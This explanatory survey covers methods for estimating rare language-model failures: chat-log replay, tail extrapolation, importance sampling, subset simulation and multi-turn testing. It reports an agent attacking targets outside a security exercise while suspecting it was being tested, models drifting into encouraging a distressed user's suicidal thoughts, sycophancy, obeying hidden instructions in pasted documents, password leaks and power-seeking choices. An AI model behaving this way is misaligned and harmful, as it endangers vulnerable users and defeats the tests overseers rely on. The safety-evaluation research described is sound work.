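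Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat prefixes set off calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty, however, became much worse. Agent behaviour was a bigger problem, with errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents than in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

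Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios to test for serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Ordinary faults such as overconfidence may drive both rankings, in which case we could learn little about rare, serious failures from either. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, and the second judge they tried was an OpenAI model too.

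OpenAI ran all of these tests itself and checked forecasts against real use only for its own models. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to check how well public conversations predict how their own models behave. A company with its own traffic could also repeat the main experiment to see whether the 1.5-fold median error depends on something peculiar to ChatGPT.

### Failures that replay cannot reach

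If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a one-in-ten chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the developer would need to replay 30 million. Estimating the failure rate takes even more, because the relative uncertainty in a count of *k* cases is roughly 1/√*k*. An estimate with about 20% uncertainty needs 25 cases, or about 250 million conversations.

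OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages is 50 times rarer than this limit. Researchers have statistical methods for estimating such low rates, but those methods need more than a random sample of replies. Replaying single replies is also poorly suited to finding harm that builds up over many turns.

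A larger sample would not help with failures that arise from new abilities or new kinds of use, because the prefixes record what people asked of the old model. If that model could not manage a week-long project on its own, few users will have asked for one, and replay cannot show how its successor would behave on the fifth day of such a project. OpenAI lists new tools, major product changes, world events and seasonal habits among the things that can make old conversations a poor guide.

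Some dangerous situations are already possible but too rare to appear in ordinary work. The Astra replay produced no flags at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. For the same system card, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Instructions that ruled out the internet more explicitly cut this to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the institute could not tell how it would behave in a real one.

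## Estimating the probability of failures never observed

Replaying conversations cannot measure a failure that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and a test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Both approaches count bad replies and ignore how close the model came to giving one. Some newer methods use this closeness to forecast failures rarer than any in the test. Others make failures more frequent, then correct the estimate for the increase.

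### Extending a line through the riskiest inputs

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, base their forecast on each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A thousand test prompts may all receive safe replies even though one of them has a 5% chance of producing a harmful reply. The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as the number of prompts grows, and they extrapolate that rise to numbers of prompts too large to test.

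1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every input in the test. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the model's own word-by-word probabilities give the answer in a single pass. Otherwise the tester has to draw many replies and count.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score can take any value, while *p* stays between 0 and 1, so the forecast can never exceed certainty.
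3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the share of inputs that score above each one: log(share above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Extend the line. The score *Q*(*n*) that one input in *n* exceeds is where the share equals 1/*n*, so *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Then convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.05. The line through those two points has *a* ≈ −5.36 and *b* ≈ −12.8.

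| Share of prompts | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.53 | 0.01 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.10 | 0.05 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.67 | 0.14 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.24 | 0.28 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.43 to the score. Someone who tries 100,000 prompts of this type should therefore expect to find one that works more than a quarter of the time. (The published paper prints the sign of *b* the wrong way round in the formula for *Q*(*n*). With that sign, the forecast for 1 in 100 would be 0.96, when the test measured 0.01.)

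The method can also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply when each of *n* prompts gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The probability of at least one harmful reply can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply, at least one is almost certain.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent numbers tends towards one of three families of curves, much as their average tends towards a bell curve. For one of these families, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of scores above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues give only a loose argument for expecting these scores to belong to the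 Gumbel family, by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, so the case for the line depends on how well it forecasts.

### How the forecasts did on older models

The main tests date from early 2025 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a model that does not refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract a particular fact. Jones and colleagues then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

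The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Errors that large make a forecast useless, and a developer cannot tell in advance which forecasts will have them.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Fitting a line to the top ten scores gave an underestimate 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time. Most of those scores come from ordinary prompts, which reveal little about the worst ones.

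Jones and colleagues also tried the method on less hostile inputs. They wrote about 100,000 sets of system instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. But a model may act differently as an agent than it does when answering multiple-choice questions.

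None of these forecasts covered deployments more than about a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further than that. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking this would take billions of queries. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask.

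### Making failures common and correcting for it

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in a million by ordinary sampling takes several million replies. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The tester builds an altered version of the model that misbehaves often, samples replies from it, and gives each harmful reply a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For *k* sampled replies *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the estimate is

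(1/*k*) × the sum, over the harmful replies, of *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *p* is now the original model's probability for the whole reply and *q* is the altered model's.

Suppose the original model gives one harmful reply, A, once in a million attempts, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each A then has a weight of 1/500,000. A thousand samples from the altered model contain about 500 of them, so the estimate is about one in a million, the correct rate.

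Suppose there is another harmful reply, B, which the original model gives nine times in a million, so the true failure rate is ten in a million. The tester did not know about B, and the altered model gives it only once in 10,000 attempts. Nine times out of ten, a thousand samples will contain no B, and the estimate will be about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. The rest of the time, B will usually appear once with a weight of 0.09, and the estimate will jump to 91 in a million, about nine times the true rate. Each estimate is therefore badly wrong, even though the estimates are correct on average.

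Long replies make this harder. The weight of a reply is the product of a ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 100-token reply will be off by a factor of almost 14,000.

Angell and colleagues build the altered model by steering. They compare a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to that activity while the model writes. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they blend the steered model's predictions with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, so about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. They found that innocent rewording could change a request's probability of a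 harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore unreliable for other wordings, but estimates for many requests, combined with extreme value theory, predicted the worst case among requests they had not tested.

Steering requires examples of the behaviour, which the tester may not have. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by retraining a copy of the model towards producing the event. The training uses a smooth signal that can improve before the event has ever happened. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and grows stronger when a few samples start to dominate the estimate.

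The tests covered more than 300 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For the rarest events in the simplest setting, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used for training. With 128 samples from GPT-2 per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical event with a probability below one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

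Those events were the appearance of certain tokens in the output, which Yang and colleagues chose because they could check the true probabilities. An agent deleting a customer's database is much harder to define and to steer towards. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on such methods as "still in its infancy". It proposes altering sampled replies step by step to reach rarer ones. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities and found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000.

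### Do the altered models fail in the same way?

Importance sampling works well only if the altered model's failures resemble the original's. Xun and colleagues tested this with PosteriorBench, their collection of genuine rare replies from a small Qwen model. Each of its 21 tasks pairs a prompt with a simple behaviour, such as swearing or switching into Chinese.

In one task, the model had to explain an idiom, and the failure was swearing, which happened in about 6 of every 100,000 replies. Finding the best system prompt the researchers could select took only about 19,000 model calls, but a typical genuine failure was about 80 billion times less likely among the failures that prompt produced than among the original model's. For a version of the model trained on genuine failures, the gap was only about 20 times, but this method took 3.7 million calls, far more than measuring the rate by ordinary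 sampling would take.

None of the more sophisticated training methods from earlier research clearly beat this simple training on genuine examples. Blending each altered model with the original, as Angell and colleagues do, made its failures more realistic but did not close the gap. The altered models whose failures were closest to the genuine ones gave the most accurate estimates of the failure rate.

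Xun and colleagues repeated some of the tests on models of about 30 billion parameters and found similar problems with the low-compute methods. They also tried two more serious behaviours in the small model, one of which was telling a user to kill themselves. Plainly instructing the model to do this never produced the behaviour in even 10% of replies, the minimum the benchmark requires. A low estimate from an altered model is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has checked that model's failures against real ones.

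Researchers can apply the same approach to inputs instead of replies. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) oversampled inputs likely to make very small models output a chosen token. They compared the results with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured on over four billion random inputs. Importance sampling was more accurate than methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity.

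But importance sampling must find at least one input that causes the failure, and Wu and Hilton point out that this may be impossible even when the probability is easy to calculate. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into a string of bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit string, yet the chance that a random input does so is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A model with a secret trigger phrase could pose the same problem, so Wu and Hilton still want methods that use a model's internal activity.

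### Working up through levels of severity

Subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate the chance of structural failures, divides one very unlikely event into several moderately unlikely steps, so the tester never has to measure a probability much below 10%. If 10% of prompts reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second and 10% of those reach a third, the chance of reaching the third is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

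RareTrap, a method that Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, applies this to language models. One test measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to a 40-token prompt. The researchers began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens. They made small random changes to the 100 prompts that produced those replies and kept a change only if the new reply also had at least 878 tokens. The rules for making and accepting changes preserve the relative probabilities of the prompts that qualify.

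This gave them a new set of 1,000 prompts, all above the first level. The longest tenth of these replies had at least 1,719 tokens, and after another round the threshold was 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 3.4 in 10,000.

The whole calculation took 3,700 prompts. A random sample of that size would have contained about one such reply.

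The method needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial products. Eshra and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling in four cases and found that the results agreed. They make no claim about its accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

However, these probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts. RareTrap generates them by choosing random points in the space where a small model represents words and taking the nearest tokens. Few people would type the results, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts for Sonnet 4.6. Generating the prompts with a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues describe the figures as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour happens in use.

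Subset simulation also needs a score that rises gradually on the way to the failure. RareTrap's two measures, reply length and the amount of repetition, work well for this, but most catastrophic failures have no obvious equivalent. For example, an agent that lists a database's files may be no closer to deleting them. A tester could ask another model to grade how close each reply came to disaster, but the method would then favour replies the grader scored highly, even if they were not close to the failure.

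### Three sources of error in the forecast

Extending a line from the riskiest inputs avoids some of these problems. It needs no altered model, and it does not require anyone to cause a large number of severe failures, which could be dangerous in itself if the model has access to real tools. But it relies on the highest scores in the test being a good guide to higher ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out what happens when they are not. They divide the error of the forecast, apart from a remainder that is small for many distributions, into three parts:

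forecast − actual = sampling noise + curvature − missing kinds of input.

Sampling noise occurs because the test prompts are drawn at random. The highest of 1,000 scores is treated as a one-in-1,000 score when the line is fitted, but by luck it may be a score that normally occurs once in 300 prompts or once in 5,000. This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. With ten scores, it makes the forecast too high on average. A different rule for placing the points can remove that bias but not the randomness.

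How the highest scores curve as prompts get rarer depends on the model. A straight line will overshoot the scores if their rise slows down and fall short if it speeds up.

The forecast will be too low if the test misses a kind of input that produces especially high scores. Suppose 3 prompts in every 1,000 use a trick that works unusually well. A test of 44 prompts will probably contain none of them, while a deployment of 900 will contain about three on average. The line will describe only the ordinary prompts, but the highest score in deployment will come from the trick.

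Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For 85,601 prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, using eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast was too low for every model at some of the deployment sizes they tried. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The forecast was not consistently better or worse for larger models.

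These forecasts used only 44 prompts, so the top ten scores made up nearly a quarter of the sample and were barely extreme. Larger samples gave different results. In a separate analysis of five WildChat measures, with 5,000 prompts in the test and 50,000 in the deployment, the average forecast was too high for four of them. For a similar measure of offensive openings, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some scores level off near a ceiling beyond the range of the test, though their checks did not settle this. A developer therefore cannot rely on adding a fixed safety margin to the forecast, because the direction of the error changes with the measure and the sample size.

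### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum respond to bad forecasts by changing the model, rather than improving the forecasting method as researchers normally do. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they extend a line from the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce the difference between the forecast and the actual scores.

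A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In an early version of the training, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure on new inputs rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore discards any adjustment that would raise an input's score.

In the first of the two main experiments, a small Qwen model was instructed never to reveal a password, and users tried to extract it. Almost all the attacks used simple templates, but about 3 in 1,000 used text that an algorithm had optimised against the model, so the test set usually contained none of the strongest attacks. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of nearly 60 before training and about 2 afterwards. Ordinary safety training, which only lowered the chance of a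 leak, cut the squared error by less than a factor of six.

Both kinds of training made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely. In a later check on a larger model, neither trained version revealed the password in 8,064 longer replies, whereas the original had done so in 388. The advantage of the new method is therefore that a small test of the trained model gives a much better idea of how safe it is, not that it makes the model safer than ordinary training does.

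In the second experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and layouts with many traps were rare. The special training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but training the agent simply to perform better cut it by a factor of 15. The special training had an advantage only after the researchers also applied a standard correction to the forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 for the special training and 26 for the performance training.

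The method was harder to apply to real prompts. In the first attempts, on toxic WildChat prompts, the forecasts became far more accurate, but the models could no longer hold a conversation and often replied with strings of asterisks. Ordinary safety training under the same conditions also ruined the models. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as successes. They then developed a version that limits how far each score can move. It reduced the squared error on WildChat by a factor of 3.2, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This is a modest improvement on a narrow measure, in a model with 600 million parameters. But it is better evidence for practical use than the larger gains in the password game, where the researchers had designed the rare attacks themselves.

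### Inputs missing from the sample

Suppose that two models are identical except that one obeys hidden instructions in pasted documents 90% of the time and the other never does, and that one prompt in 50,000 contains such a document. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including none of these documents, in which case both models get the same scores and the same forecast. Suppose that forecast is 0.28 for the worst prompt in 100,000, as in the worked example. It may be right for the safe model, but the true figure for the other is 0.9. A better formula would not help, because the test data are the same for both models.

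Schwarzer and Niekum prove a related result for cases where the test and the deployment use different inputs. The test and deployment scores can be almost identical overall by two standard measures of similarity, while their extremes are arbitrarily far apart. When they created such a mismatch in the password game by taking test prompts only from the mildest type of attack, the squared forecast error rose from about 3 to 14. Training could correct for this, but only because the training data included the stronger attacks.

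The other methods have the same limitation. Importance sampling estimates the failure rate for inputs the tester has chosen, and subset simulation explores only the prompts its generator can produce. Someone has to find the kind of input they miss in another way, such as through red-teaming or an incident report.

A tester can estimate the failure rate by multiplying how often a dangerous input occurs by how often the model fails when it receives one. If one prompt in 50,000 contains hidden instructions and the model obeys them 90% of the time, it will fail about 18 times per million prompts. This calculation works when the dangerous input is a single prompt that the tester can copy. When the danger comes from weeks of conversation and stored memories, the tester has to recreate all of that before measuring how often the model fails.

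## Long conversations and the states that tests do not reach

A tester can recreate a dangerous conversation once someone has identified it, but finding it in advance is much harder because there are too many possible conversations to try. Suppose each message from a user belongs to one of ten kinds, such as a question, a complaint or a change of subject. There are then 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty messages. A developer who tested a billion sequences a day would need about 270 million years to test them all.

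Thirty notes about the user in stored memory, each either present or absent, multiply the number by about a billion. Files and tool results multiply it again. This count still treats all messages of one kind as identical, although a single word can change the reply, as Claude Haiku's answers to simple sums showed.

Most of these histories make no difference to safety. If someone asks for a pancake recipe, it hardly matters whether the conversation began with football or tax, so a tester only needs to find the features of a history that do matter. But conversations don't develop at random. A frightened person who gets sympathetic agreement may go a little further in the next message, and the model then replies to a conversation that contains its own earlier agreement. The conversation can therefore reach a state that would almost never appear in a random sample.

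Each step on the way may look acceptable. Suppose a grader scores replies from 0 (safe) to 100 (dangerous), and a reviewer checks any reply that scores at least 5 points more than the one before. Fifteen rises of 4 points in a row would take the conversation from 0 to 60 without a review. Reviewing every reply above a fixed score would catch this, but it would still miss danger that comes from a combination of messages. For example, a question about finding a new home for a dog is ordinary unless the user wrote an hour earlier that they did not expect to be alive next week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same problem across separate chats, where the later one can look harmless without the earlier one.

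### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a summary by some of the family's lawyers, the parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over several months and helped him plan his death. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

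The parents' account relies on Adam's chat logs and describes a gradual change. He started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. The parents allege that it first encouraged him to think positively, then began giving him information about methods in January. They also allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family, although it repeatedly advised him to seek help. In their account, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged his messages many times and nobody acted. They allege that before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model he used, it had removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide.

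OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death devastating but denying responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had avoided its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as inventing a character. It also said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, and that, by his own account, people he turned to for help had ignored him. OpenAI argued that he had broken its terms of use.

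Both sides could be right about much of what ChatGPT wrote. The same months of conversation can contain a hundred referrals to help and the replies the parents describe, and a test that averaged scores over single replies might rate such a conversation as fairly safe. The parties disagree about whether ChatGPT's replies contributed to Adam's death and whether OpenAI is legally responsible, and no court has decided either question.

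On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned their intentions, then many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or after how many messages, but the statement is important evidence because the company had access to far more long conversations than any outside researcher.

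The lawsuit is now part of a larger group. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined twelve cases in February and paused them until a judge took charge of the joint proceeding. OpenAI supported the coordination, but the Raines opposed it. The families who requested it blame several of the same features for their harms, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal, a news site, counted 33 coordinated lawsuits on 1 December 2026.

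In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had a few philosophical conversations over three months and no history of mental illness. If that is accurate, the harm did not require the very long chat history that people often imagine in these cases. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgement because early court filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

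Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against the company on 14 October, following Florida in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The suits will probably take years, and a verdict about one death would not show how often similar conversations occur.

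### How behaviour changes over a conversation

Experiments can show whether a model's behaviour shifts, without putting a vulnerable person at risk. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026). Developers train a language model to behave as a helpful assistant, but it can also play many other characters. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of open models playing a wide range of characters, then subtracted the average of that activity from the activity of the ordinary assistant. The difference gives a direction, the assistant axis, which they can use to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character.

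They then had other AI models play users in several kinds of conversation. Coding conversations kept the tested models close to the assistant character. Emotional, therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the model's own nature tended to move them away from it. In one example, a simulated user in distress talked to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which moved steadily along the axis and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes this example.

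In their case studies, Lu and colleagues found three common causes of drift: a single prompt designed to produce bad behaviour, a user who escalated slowly, and the natural course of the conversation. They consider the last especially worrying because the user never asked for anything unsafe.

To test whether the drift caused the harm, they replayed conversations while preventing the model's activity from moving too far. If **h** is the activity at one layer of the model, **v** is the assistant axis with length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed, the correction is

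**h**′ = **h** + max(0, τ − **h**·**v**) **v**.

**h**·**v** is the model's position on the axis. If it is 3 and the minimum is 5, the correction adds 2 in the direction of the assistant, but if it is 6, nothing changes. This technique, called activation capping, reduced harmful replies in the case studies.

That is good evidence that the drift contributed to the harm, because the user's messages were the same in both versions. But keeping them the same makes the replay less realistic, since a real person who received a calmer reply at turn 10 would probably have written something different at turn 11. The most vivid results come from a handful of selected conversations, so they do not show how often drift leads to harm. According to the textbook, the main direction along which a model's characters differ also may not match the assistant axis in every model.

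Models can also drift from their instructions during a conversation. In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots talk to each other, each with its own system instructions, and checked repeatedly whether the chatbots were still following them. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly within eight rounds. Both are very old models, so the speed of their drift is weak evidence about current ones.

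*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a larger 2025 study by Philippe Laban and colleagues, tested how 15 models perform when a user's instructions arrive a piece at a time. The models were given tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, either in a single message or over several messages from a simulated user. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread over several messages. Models did almost as well as normal when they received the same pieces all at once, so the wording was not the main problem. When the pieces came separately, models tended to guess at a solution too early and then rely on the guess. The study measured competence rather than safety, but a model that settles too early on the idea that a user is writing fiction could make a similar mistake.

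Personal history can also make models more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' replies with and without this context. Memory profiles, which are short summaries of the information a model has about a user, produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even with invented context, so some of the effect may not depend on personal information.

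For agents, a long series of steps gives errors more chances to accumulate. An agent that performs each step correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, if the errors are independent, which they may not be. Akshit Sinha and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) asked models to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns, and edited the record of earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the models were to make another, and larger models showed this effect too. Models that reasoned before answering did not, which suggests that the effect matters less for today's best agents. But those agents can still act on a false belief. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy at step 5 may reason correctly from then on and still delete the data at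 step 80.

These experiments support OpenAI's statement that behaviour can get worse in long conversations, but they don't establish a safe number of turns. A long coding session may cause less drift than a short conversation about despair.

### Testing with simulated users

Replaying single replies from real conversations cannot show where a new model would lead a conversation over the next fifty turns, so testers need someone to talk to it. Employing people to act out severe distress for weeks would be slow and possibly harmful to them, so testers usually have another model play the distressed user.

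The tester writes a profile with a goal, a mood and some facts that the simulated user will reveal only gradually. The profile might describe a student who wants help with an essay and has stopped sleeping, but will mention the sleep problem only if the assistant seems friendly. It can also specify how the user reacts, perhaps trusting the assistant more after praise and changing the subject after being referred to a doctor. The tester runs the same profile many times because small differences in early replies can lead to very different conversations. A grader then reads each whole conversation, since the problem may not be visible in any one reply.

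Simulated users are often easier to deal with than real ones. Tarek Naous and colleagues tested this in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) by training a model on the users' side of real conversations. GPT-4o completed 74.6% of a set of coding and maths tasks when an ordinary chat model played the user, but 57.4% when the specially trained model did. The researchers also found that better assistants made worse simulated users. Developers train assistants to be clear and cooperative, which many people asking for help are not.

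Test results also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Preethi Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer service tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with real people, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a developer could not correct the scores by adjusting them all by the same amount.

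Both studies concern practical tasks with a correct result. A teenager hiding suicidal thoughts is probably much harder to imitate than a customer returning shoes, and researchers have much less data to check the imitation against. Simulated conversations are useful for discovering how a model can go wrong, but their failure rates are poor estimates of the rates among real users.

### Finding the turn where behaviour changes

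When investigators have a real conversation that ended badly, they can test the model from earlier points in it. Suppose a conversation has 64 user messages and the model gives a dangerous reply to the last one. The investigators cut the conversation off after message 32 and ask the same safety-relevant question 1,000 times. If they find no dangerous replies, they try again after message 48. If 30 of those 1,000 replies are dangerous, the change probably happened between the two points, so they try message 40. By halving the interval each time, they locate the change in about six rounds.

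This shortcut assumes that the danger rises once and stays high. If it comes and goes, the search may find only one of several changes, so it is worth checking some points in between. After finding a change, investigators can delete or rewrite nearby messages to see whether the danger disappears. They may find that a sentence in the model's own reply mattered more than anything the user wrote.

Prefixes from an old model need careful interpretation because they contain that model's replies, including the ones that helped create the dangerous state. A new model that responds safely can recover from its predecessor's mistakes, but one that responds badly might never have reached that state by itself. A developer needs to know both how often the new model gets into such a state and how often it fails there, because lowering either rate would reduce the overall failure rate.

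To test memory, the developer holds one conversation, lets the system save whatever it normally would, and then starts another with a new request. The developer repeats that request with an empty memory for comparison. A third run with unrelated memories is also useful because Jain and colleagues found that almost any added context can change some models' behaviour. The developer should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that treats every past mention of sadness as an emergency would get a perfect score.

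In May 2026, OpenAI reported tests of long conversations and of series of separate ones. It had introduced safety summaries, short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones when there is a serious safety concern. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively.

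The improvements are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the starting rates. If they are relative, a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, cutting failures by three-quarters, or from 10% to 15%, leaving most failures in place. The tests used difficult cases, so their failure rates would not represent ordinary use. OpenAI had earlier reported, after an update in October 2025, that its model was more than 95% reliable in longer conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

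### Limits on length and memory

If long conversations weaken safeguards, the simplest response is to shorten them. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. A company could go further and end every conversation after a set number of messages, or erase the product's memory of the user each night. Either measure would remove a huge number of untested states, and nobody would need to find the dangerous ones first.

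Almost everyone interrupted by a fixed limit on conversation length would be in no danger. If one long conversation in 100,000 becomes dangerous, the limit would interrupt 99,999 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. Someone writing a book or managing a chronic illness would have to explain everything again, and would probably leave out something important. A person in distress may feel rejected by a sudden cut-off when they most need a referral to human help.

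Erasing memory can also remove warning signs. If someone mentions suicide in one chat and asks a related question in another, a model without memory receives only the question. OpenAI's safety summaries are a sensible response because they keep the warning and drop other personal details. But the company then keeps notes on people's most private moments, and the notes are sometimes wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could make the model needlessly cautious in later conversations until the note expired.

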